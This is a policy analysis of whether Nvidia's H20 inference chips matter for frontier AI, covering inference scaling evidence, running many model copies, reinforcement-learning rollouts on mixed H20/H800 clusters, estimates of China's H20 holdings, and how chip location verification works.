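A developer can use H20s to make AI more powerful in two ways, which need very different numbers of chips. It can spend more inference on one problem, by having the model reason for longer, try repeatedly or work for hours as an agent (a model that uses software tools and acts on what they return). Or it can run more copies of the model at once, on many problems.

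### More inference on one problem

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. A chart in the announcement showed o1's score on a hard mathematics exam rising with the amount of inference compute it used. Ord (2025) recounts in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this set off intense speculation that developers would now scale up inference as they had scaled up training. But the chart covered only one model on one exam, and that model is now long out of date.

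Evaluators have since run better experiments that keep the model fixed and vary the number of tokens it may use. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, did this with hacking exercises in which the model must break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved an additional 8% or so of the tasks when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

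A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the gains as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the human time. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. On those figures, a developer that can't supply enough tokens can't use agents to complete the longest tasks.

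Results in other fields are more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) raised the inference budgets of six models well above those evaluators normally use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
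| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software results look worse than they are because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure, however, comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

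HealthBench is an exception, since using 600 times as many tokens barely improved scores. This is probably because a model has no way to check medical advice, whereas it can run a program to see whether it works. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. Extra inference therefore helps most with code, mathematics and hacking, where a model can usually check whether it has succeeded.

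### How quickly the returns diminish

If each doubling of the compute budget adds the same number of points, each further point takes more compute than the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares these returns with those of a simple alternative, making many independent attempts and keeping the best.

Suppose one side makes n attempts at a problem and the other makes m, all equally skilled. The best of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the side with n attempts wins with odds of n to m. The Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, sets odds of 10 to 1 at 400 points. So on any task:

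Elo gain from independent attempts = 400 × log₁₀(n / m)

Ten times as many attempts are worth 400 points. An agent that learns from its earlier work ought to beat that.

Liu and colleagues gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning. The agents kept improving throughout, and at small budgets several of them gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than that in the pooled results, so starting afresh would have used the tokens better. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions scored 264 points more than a single long session with the same total budget, enough to win about 82% of the time. In programming contests, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

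Performance also depends on how a model uses its tokens. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from the American developer Anthropic, on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, the best of several independent tries succeeded on 80% of the tasks, compared with 57.8% when the model revised its work after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, revision succeeded on 93.3% and independent tries on about 78%.

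Some systems stop benefiting from more inference compute. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the performance of ten leading models plateaued on long runs, and that parallel attempts helped less than they could have because the models were poor at picking out the right answer. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open models with 32 billion parameters did best on a mathematics exam at 12,000 tokens and got worse with more. These models are small by current standards, so they are a poor guide to the frontier.

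For chip policy, the price of these runs matters more than the shape of the curve. AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Ten thousand of them would cost about $100,000, enough to rent 14 H20s for a year at StepFun's assumed price of $0.80 per chip-hour. A billion tokens would cost about $200 at AISI's average rate, although the newest models may cost more. A shortage of chips won't stop a government or company from using a lot of inference compute on a few important problems, but it starts to matter when they want to do the same for millions of problems.

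### What extra inference cannot replace

A stronger model can do more with the same inference budget. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16 steps on the same budget and never finished. Compute still mattered, because no model finished the attack on fewer than 30 million tokens.

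It is unclear how much further Mythos Preview could have improved with more tokens. The version in AISI's first evaluation was still improving at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer version levelled off before that point, with an average score below the maximum.

The same dependence shows up in abstract puzzles. ARC Prize, an American foundation, sets puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first set in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* argued that GPT-4 could not have matched those results with any amount of extra compute. Six months later, reasoning models from every major developer failed the second set.

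Software can also matter more than compute. On ARC-AGI-3, the current set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 when the surrounding program kept only the notes the model chose to save. With a program that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $19,000 at a lower reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI says that similar changes tripled an earlier model's score while reducing the number of tokens it wrote. ARC Prize's cost figures are therefore only weak evidence for inference scaling. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a single model's scores typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

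The need for strong model weights is a serious objection if the chip buyer has none, but a much weaker one for Chinese developers, who train their own large models and publish many of them. They may still be unable to match a better model by running more inference on a somewhat weaker one.

### Running more copies

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that the same chips can then run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the number in the millions. Ord points out that long reasoning uses up this capacity. If a model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the developer can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number at 1% of the speed.

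LMSYS measured 32 simultaneous conversations per decode chip on H20s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each at about 24 tokens per second. If a fleet of 100,000 H20s used a quarter of its chips for decode, it could run roughly 800,000 copies of the model at once. Agents with long histories would need more memory, which could make the number much lower, but the fleet could still run hundreds of thousands of copies of a large model. A fleet of that size is plausible. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024 alone, most of which probably went to China.

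Somala's main example of what many copies of an AI system could do is automated research, in which they design and test improvements to AI. More copies can explore more ideas, and early breakthroughs make later ones easier, so he argues that even a small lead in inference capacity could become decisive.

But ideas need testing, and many tests involve training a model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, estimates how a leading developer would divide its compute once AI did most of its research. It allots 5–10% to running the AI researchers, 20% to generating synthetic training data and 35% to experiments. These figures are guesses, but even these forecasters, who take automated research very seriously, expect experiments to use several times as much compute as the AI researchers. A developer with plenty of H20s but few fast training chips might therefore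 have more ideas than it could test.

Tasks that need no experiments don't have this limit. A developer could have thousands of agents write software, or search thousands of networks for weaknesses, and double the output by doubling the chips. The jobs are separate, so the chips don't have to be in the same building.

### How developers divide their compute

Developers spend heavily on inference, as we would expect if it matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, compared with a reported $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Inference's share rose even though OpenAI's research compute budget also grew, to a projected $9 billion or so.

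There is a theoretical reason to expect developers to split spending roughly evenly between training and inference. They can get the same performance by training a model more or by having it do more inference per task. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that, if developers can trade one for the other freely, they should spend comparable amounts on each. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude more training. At that rate, the cheapest way to reach a given performance is to spend about 70 cents on inference for every dollar on training.

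A split between "research" and "inference" compute understates how much inference developers do, because generating synthetic data is inference but counts as research. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs for released models took only 9.6% of research compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two being Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Nobody outside the companies can say how much inference the split leaves out.

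Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. At $0.80 an hour, those sums would rent about 20,000 and 31,000 H20s for a year. A shipment of that size would be tiny for Nvidia, but it could match a well-known Chinese developer's entire annual research compute budget.

A million H20s, Nvidia's estimated production of the chip in 2024, would provide little computing power compared with what the leading American developers have. They would be worth between 150,000 and 330,000 H100s, depending on how much of the work was decode. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the H20s would come to less than a fifth of OpenAI's capacity.

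Most AI chips do work that has little to do with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, image generators and social media recommendation systems. The enormous number of chips used for inference is therefore not, on its own, a reason to govern all of them.

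### Ord's argument about compute thresholds

Some AI rules apply only to models whose training computation exceeds a threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set it at 10²⁶. Ord argues that inference scaling undermines these rules, because extra inference can make a model below the threshold perform like one above it. In his example, a user increases inference 10,000-fold on a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. That is four factors of ten, each worth 0.7 factors of ten in training computation, so the model would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ operations.

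A regulator could also count inference compute, but the rule would then depend on how the model was used as well as on the model itself. Ord suggests a lower training compute threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though he concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

His argument also implies that if capable AI needs a great deal of inference, stolen or openly published weights are worth less to anyone without the hardware to run them, so control over hardware becomes more valuable. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many sites, so governments would learn less by watching the largest data centres. By the same 0.7 rule, a developer limited to a tenth of its rival's training compute could catch up by using about 27 times as much inference per task. A country with many H20s and few H100s would be in that position, although it could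 run only a twenty-seventh as many copies.

Ord acknowledges the main weakness in this argument, which is that many methods hit a plateau that no amount of inference can overcome. The 2026 experiments support this. Raising the budget about 80-fold added some 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and nothing in AISI's work comes near a useful 10,000-fold increase on one task. Training thresholds also keep some of their value because they direct regulators to the models with the most training, which are still the ones that extra inference helps most. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones mostly kept improving.

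Replacing training thresholds with controls on inference chips would also do little to catch Ord's most worrying case, in which a user applies a huge increase in inference compute to a handful of important tasks. At AISI's prices, that user needs very few chips, so a chip rule would miss the case almost as easily as a training threshold does.

### Whether cheaper tokens make hardware matter less

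The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Somala estimates that DeepSeek-R1 costs about one twenty-seventh as much to run as OpenAI's o1, with competitive performance. He calculates that a country with one-fifteenth of its rival's hardware but 30 times the efficiency could do twice as much inference.

The calculation is right, but its assumption that the lead in efficiency will last is doubtful. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers can use them too. If both sides become 30 times more efficient, the one with 15 times the hardware still does 15 times as much.

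As tokens get cheaper, any fixed task costs less and needs fewer chips. A hacking attempt that costs $10 today, for example, may cost $1 later. Hardware controls can therefore delay the spread of a particular ability but are unlikely to prevent it.

At the frontier, demand for chips has so far grown as AI has become cheaper to run. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. This suggests that efficiency gains are not making hardware unimportant. Developers seem to spend the savings on longer tasks and more agents.

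### Which uses are frontier-relevant

Call a chip frontier-relevant if a developer could obtain enough of them to change materially what the most capable AI systems can do or how widely they can be run. The answer then depends on the use:

- Running a large fleet of agents on a strong model qualifies. Output grows with the number of chips, and tens of thousands of H20s would make a real difference to a Chinese developer. The case is better for software and hacking than for AI research, where experiments may be the bottleneck.
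- Long runs on a few hard problems don't qualify. They can produce dangerous results, but they take so few chips that the supply of H20s hardly affects them.
- Serving a top model to the public is a borderline case. It does affect how widely the model runs, and the revenue can pay for research, but most of the conversations are ordinary ones.
- Serving small or older models doesn't qualify, however many chips it takes. Nor do recommendation systems and most image generation.
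- Producing rollouts and synthetic data for training could matter more than any of these, because the gains become part of the next model and its users don't have to pay for the inference again. That depends on how well H20s fit into a training run.

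## Training frontier models on H20-class chips

Developers train a large model in two main phases. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, improves how it reasons and carries out tasks. H20s are too slow for a frontier-sized pretraining run unless the developer has an enormous number of them. They are better suited to reinforcement learning, because much of that work is generating text (decode).

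### Pretraining

In pretraining, the chips process whole passages of text at once, so they do a lot of arithmetic on every byte they fetch. As in prefill, computing speed sets the pace:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice.

As of September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, then xAI's flagship model, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. IFP gives 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, and describes DeepSeek-V3 as about the same size. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

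| Training run | Number of chips | Time on H20s | Time on H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 100,000 | about 980 days | about 146 days |
| DeepSeek-V3's size | 100,000 | 7 days | 1 day |
| DeepSeek-V3's size | 10,000 | 68 days | 10 days |

The 40% utilization figure is high, since Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining in its own cost estimates. At 25%, the Grok 4 run would take more than four years on 100,000 H20s and about eight months on 100,000 H100s.

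A developer could make up for slow chips by using more of them, and about 670,000 H20s have the computing speed of 100,000 H100s. But the chips in a pretraining run have to combine their results at every step, which gets harder as the number of machines grows. H20 machines may also have fewer network connections to other machines. Each eight-chip H20 machine had four network adapters and each H800 machine had eight in the two test clusters of *RailWave* (2026), a paper on communication between chips.

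A cluster of 10,000 H20s can pretrain a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in a little over two months. Such a model would be valuable, since V3 was the base for DeepSeek-R1. But Grok 4's training run was about 140 times as large as V3's, and Grok 4 is already more than a year old.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The model generates rollouts, usually several attempts at each task.
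2. Software scores the attempts. It may compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run the tests for a piece of code. When a task has no simple check, another model may grade the attempts.
3. A training program updates the weights, so that the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.
4. The program sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again.

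The first step is mostly decode when the task is a short question with a long answer. *TAILROLL* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, on competition mathematics with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, and at least one answer in ten reached 15,840 tokens. During the update, however, the whole attempt already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens together, as in pretraining.

Generation usually takes more than half of the loop's time but only about a quarter of its operations, so counting operations understates how much of the time generation takes. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, while learning from it takes about six: two to run the model forwards and four to work backwards through it and calculate the changes.

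Answers also vary greatly in length, and a few long ones can delay everything else. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed a batch from a model with 7 billion weights. Half the answers were complete within 13 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last one took 88 seconds. The chips were working on the last 1% of the answers for two-thirds of the time. In the coding-agent tasks profiled in *Heddle* (2026), the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median.

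Towards the end of such a batch, each chip has only a few answers left to work on, so most of its computing power goes unused. This wastes less money on an H20, which costs about a third as much as an H800. Adding chips doesn't speed up the longest answers much, because it mainly lets the developer run more copies of the model, each of which generates text at the same speed as before.

The simplest remedy for this waiting is asynchronous training, in which the update starts on the attempts that are ready while the model continues with the rest. Some attempts then come from a slightly out-of-date version of the model. In *StreamRL*, a system from Peking University and StepFun (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model with 32 billion weights learned from attempts one version old and improved about as fast as with fresh ones. In *RollArt*, a system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University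 of Science and Technology (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), allowing a lag of two versions slightly slowed the later part of training, so the generating chips can fall only a little behind.

Once the two stages run at the same time, they can run on different chips. They can also be in different data centres, because the only large transfer between them is the new weights. Zhong and colleagues sent a 72-billion-weight model over an 80-gigabit-per-second link in under ten seconds, less than 2% of the time for one round of the loop. That speed requires about one byte per weight, and the more usual two bytes would take about 14 seconds. A trillion-weight model would take 100 seconds at one byte per weight.

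In *Weave*, Wu, Cao and colleagues describe running rollouts and updates on separate clusters as the emerging standard for reinforcement learning. This arrangement suits a developer with H20s spread across several medium-sized sites that it could not link well enough for pretraining.

### How much of the time goes on rollouts

In most measurements on small models, rollouts take up about two-thirds of each training step. *EfficientRollout* found 58% to 71% over the first 20 steps, averaging 64%. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts use 70% of the computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.

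The share of time spent generating answers doesn't always rise with their length. *TAILROLL* states that it does, but the paper's timings give 66% with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 62% with 16,000. Longer answers also give the update more to process.

Training an agent also involves work besides generation and weight updates. Gao and colleagues used 32 H800s to train an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software. Generation took 54% of an average step, updates took 23%, and setting up the sandboxes in which the agent worked took 15%. When some sandboxes failed to start, the average step grew from 366 seconds to 513, a delay that faster or more plentiful H20s would not have reduced.

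The share of time each stage takes also depends on how many chips the developer gives it, so the division of chips is a useful second measure. Alibaba used RollArt to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights for Qoder, its coding product, on more than 3,000 GPUs. Five GPUs generated rollouts for every one that did updates. Even then, the GPUs doing updates spent up to 62% of a round waiting for rollouts, and the longest round took an hour and a half. This is the best public evidence that rollouts also dominate at commercial scale, though it comes from one company and one model.

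Some of that time is avoidable. *TAILROLL* reduced rollout time by 34% at the 16,000-token limit by moving unfinished answers between chips and ending some of them early, which shortened the whole step by 22%. Such scheduling reduces the number of chips a given training run needs, whether or not they are H20s.

### Rollouts on H20s, updates on faster chips

Several Chinese groups have tested using H20s to generate rollouts and H800s to update the weights. Zhong and colleagues ran the rollouts for a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 H20s in a separate data centre and kept the updates on H800s. For the same hardware cost, throughput was 23% to 31% higher than when H800s did both jobs.

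*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025) compared clusters mixing H800s and H20s with all-H800 and all-H20 clusters on equal budgets, at rental prices of $5.28 an hour for the H800 and $1.85 for the H20. The mixed cluster was the fastest in every comparison, and the all-H20 cluster was by far the slowest.

Gao and colleagues kept 32 H800s for updates and varied only the chips that generated rollouts. They compared 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and a mixture of 64 H800s and 24 H20s, all at about the same cost.

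| Test | Model size (billions of weights) | Mixed hardware compared with | Advantage of mixed hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | 7 | H800s only | 1.23 to 1.31 times the output per unit of cost |
| Yan and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 | H800s only | 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast |
| Yan and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 | H20s only | 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast |
| Gao and colleagues | 8 to 32 | H800s only for rollouts | 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast |
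| Gao and colleagues | 8 to 32 | H20s only for rollouts | 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast |

The savings are useful but not enormous. In one of Yan and colleagues' comparisons, a cluster costing $86.64 an hour, the price of 8 H800s and 24 H20s, trained about as fast as 24 H800s costing $126.72 an hour. In effect, 24 H20s replaced 16 H800s.

Updates still need fast chips. Yan and colleagues' costs per token imply that one H800 did as much updating as about nine H20s. By the speeds they list, five H20s should have matched one H800, and they attribute part of the shortfall to the difficulty of training on so many chips at once. However, they list a lower speed for the H800 than other papers do, and if their chips actually had the higher speed, the expected number would be nearly seven. Either way, the H20 did worse at updates than its datasheet suggests, which is also a bad sign for pretraining on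 very large numbers of H20s.

For rollouts, the H20's value depends heavily on the task. Gao and colleagues ran two tasks on six H20s and on two H800s, a set that costs about the same. On mathematics problems that the model solved in a few turns, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s, so each H20 was worth 0.42 to 0.68 of an H800. On FrozenLake, a simple game that takes 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took as little as 53% as long as the H20s. In that case, each H20 was worth only about 0.18 of an H800, barely above the ratio of their computing speeds, 0.15.

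The difference comes from prefill, because after each turn of the game the model has to process a new observation on top of a growing history, even when the software reuses earlier work. Many of the tasks developers now care most about, such as fixing software or browsing the web, also take dozens of turns. *SortedRL* predicts that agent training will make rollouts an even larger part of the work, and that may well happen. But if the extra work is largely prefill, the H20 will do much of it badly.

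Splitting rollouts further, with prefill on H800s and decode on H20s, recovers some of the loss. Gao and colleagues found that this made software-engineering rollouts 3% to 5% faster for a dense model and 11% to 21% faster for a mixture-of-experts model, compared with running both stages on the same chips.

Yan and colleagues' figures for rollouts look more favourable, at about 0.95 of an H800 per H20. However, they list the H800's memory bandwidth as 2 TB/s, while the other two groups list 3.35 TB/s, so Yan and colleagues were probably comparing the H20 with a weaker chip. They also had to send new weights over a slow link between the two kinds of chip, which took 13.5% of the training time, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone. Gao and colleagues had the same problem and largely solved it by sending most of the weights in the background. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this kept the delay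 under 10 seconds a step, when it would otherwise have been 157 seconds.

All three groups used Qwen models or close relatives. The conventional key-value cache in these models suits the H20 better than DeepSeek's compressed one, so the savings could shrink or disappear for a developer training a DeepSeek-style model. The tested models are also small, with at most 32 billion weights. Chinese groups experiment with H20s because US rules kept better chips from them. An American developer can buy chips with both more bandwidth and more computing speed, so it has little reason to build this kind of system.

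Cost may not be the best measure for a Chinese developer. Suppose one has 60,000 H800-class chips and divides them as Alibaba did, with 10,000 for updates and 50,000 for rollouts. Based on Gao and colleagues' mathematics results, 74,000 to 119,000 H20s could take over the rollouts, freeing 50,000 fast chips for pretraining, experiments or more updates. Tasks like FrozenLake would require more than 280,000 H20s. These estimates are rough, but on this basis H20s could be valuable to a developer that can't buy more fast chips at any reasonable price.

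### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

How much this matters depends on how much of a frontier model's training is reinforcement learning, which the leading developers don't publish. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI used a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, the large improvements between those models came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Kourabi and Patel also describe the leading developers as concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning. This is evidence that reinforcement learning matters, but it doesn't show what share of training it makes up.

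The only direct claim about reinforcement learning's share of training compute is second-hand. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post, the code-editor company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. This may be true, but reinforcement learning can more easily exceed pretraining compute when the base model is small, and Cursor's position differs from that of a company pretraining its own frontier model.

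Epoch AI describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Developers may therefore need less compute than the early results implied, although they may use the compute they save for more training.

Reinforcement learning's share of training operations would understate its demand for chips. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference. At the midpoints of 12.5% and 25%, an operation in reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as one in pretraining. The table shows the results for two illustrative shares of operations, assuming that rollouts take 65% of the time in reinforcement learning.

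| Reinforcement learning's share of training operations | Its share of chip time | Rollouts' share of all training chip time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 67% | 43% |

Moving rollouts to H20s would help modestly if the share is 10%, but it would take nearly half of the training work off the fast chips if the share is 50%. The public evidence isn't enough to establish which figure is closer to current practice, and the share probably differs between developers. These figures cover only the training of the released model, which takes a minority of research compute. Developers also generate rollouts in experiments that never lead to a release.

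Epoch AI notes that some tasks become possible only through more reinforcement learning, so a developer with too little rollout capacity can't always compensate by letting the finished model think for longer.

### How many H20s China has, and what they have done

IFP's much-quoted figure of 1.3 million H20s refers to orders, not chips in use. In April 2025, IFP took the at least $16 billion worth of H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered and divided it by a price of about $12,000 per chip. It estimated that roughly a million H20s were already in China.

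Nvidia can't have filled most of those orders before the US government restricted the chip. Its H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025 would be about 380,000 chips at IFP's price, and some of those may already be counted in the million. It is unclear how many more arrived after the government relented in July 2025. A reasonable guess is that the fleet is somewhere above a million chips, but not as large as the 2.3 million reached by adding all the orders to the million.

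The size of such a fleet depends enormously on the measure. For 1.3 million H20s:

- by TPP: 1,300,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,830 = about 195,000 H100s
- by memory bandwidth: 1,300,000 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 = about 1.55 million H100s

IFP described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips, which was then the largest in the world. That is true of the number of chips. In total computing speed, the order was about equal to Colossus, because Colossus used the faster H100. The order had nearly eight times the memory bandwidth of Colossus.

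Neither measure quite fits reinforcement learning. Based on Gao and colleagues' results for mathematics, 1.3 million H20s would generate rollouts as fast as 550,000 to 880,000 H800s. The H20 does better here than when serving DeepSeek's models commercially under heavy load, partly because the Qwen models suit it and partly because each chip has little arithmetic to do while the last long answers in a batch finish.

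Even pretraining is possible in theory at that scale. At 40% utilisation, all 1.3 million chips together could complete the Grok 4 run in 75 days. If the three buyers had ordered equally, one buyer's share could complete it in about 226 days. But that buyer would have to link more than 400,000 chips into one training system, and utilisation would probably be below 40%.

IFP argued that the buyers were likely to build similar but much smaller clusters, and that doing so would break the law. US rules bar the use of the H20 in a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system with at least 200 petaflops of single-precision computing speed (200 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed. To stay below it, the three companies would have had to divide their order among nearly 500 separate clusters. IFP's conclusion that they wouldn't do this seems likely,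 but it is an inference from the size of the order and how companies usually build data centres.

IFP's claim that Tencent had already built such a cluster is also an inference. Tencent's public code repository for Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s. IFP calculated that pretraining the model on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken between four and nine months, judged that too slow to be plausible, and concluded that Tencent must have used more. Nine months is the more realistic figure, because four assumes 90% utilisation. The argument's weak point is its assumption that Tencent pretrained the model on H20s. As IFP acknowledges, the instructions in the repository cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job in which the developer trains a finished model a little further. If Tencent used H20s only for fine-tuning, the calculation doesn't apply.

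IFP's claim about DeepSeek is stronger but is not about H20s. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. (IFP also gives four months in one place, but the formula above gives about 50 days at 40% utilisation, which fits the shorter time.) Together, the H800s had about five times the computing speed in the supercomputer definition. This example shows that a Chinese developer built a cluster of that size, but it doesn't show whether H20s could have been used to train V3.

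The documented uses of H20s are therefore mostly inference, including rollouts. Ant Group has served DeepSeek's models on them, and the mixed-hardware experiments used at most 208 at a time. A Chinese company may well be generating rollouts on many more, since China has the chips and the method works, but the published experiments don't show this.

### Rollouts without H20s

Rollouts don't require H20s. *OrchestrRL* (2026) used 40 H800s for rollouts and 32 for updates. *CTRL* (2026) runs both stages on the same chips at the same time, and tests this on H100s, A800s and RTX 4090 gaming cards. If that approach works well on large clusters, rollouts could use memory bandwidth on fast chips that would otherwise go unused, and there would be less reason to buy separate chips for rollouts.

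Rollouts also tolerate unreliable hardware better than the rest of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes RLBoost, a system that uses spare GPUs only for rollouts because their owner may take them back at any moment. Losing a chip during a rollout wastes one unfinished attempt, while losing one during an update can interrupt the whole step.

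The chips don't have to come from Nvidia either. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) generated rollouts on a mixture of H800s and two cheaper accelerators, the BI-V150 and the A910X. They assigned long answers to the chips with the most bandwidth and large batches of short answers to the cheapest chips, which raised output by up to 48% over the best existing scheduling method. The table uses their prices and adds the H20 at StepFun's assumed price of $0.80 an hour.

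| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Price per hour | Bandwidth (GB/s) per dollar an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 4,000 | $0.80 | 5,000 |
| BI-V150 | 800 | $0.22 | about 3,600 |
| A910X | 1,935 | $0.67 | about 2,900 |
| H800 | 3,350 | $2.00 | about 1,700 |

The H20 offers the most bandwidth per dollar, about 40% more than the BI-V150 and three times as much as the H800. The BI-V150 has only 32 GB of memory and a slow connection to other chips, so it would be a poor substitute for the H20 on very large models. A developer that lost access to H20s would pay more for rollouts or generate fewer of them, but it could still train models with reinforcement learning.

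## What each governance feature would do on an inference chip

The value of a governance feature on an H20 depends on whether the US bars the chip from China or licenses its sale there. Under a licence, the feature can catch only buyers who break terms that it can check.

### Location verification

The usual method has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number.
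2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.

The time gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 ms means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because radio links can be faster than fibre. That raises the limit to 1,500 km.

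Slow networks and the time needed for signing can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. An owner can therefore show that a chip is where it should be, and an inspector treats a late or missing reply as a reason to investigate. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply over fibre from Shenzhen would take at least 26 ms to reach a Singapore server, and a reply in 10 ms would rule Shenzhen out. The same 10 ms reply to a server in Hanoi would leave both Shenzhen and Guangzhou possible, because they are within 1,000 km. The Chinese border is less than 150 km from Hanoi, so the server would have to be very close to the chip to show that the chip is outside China.

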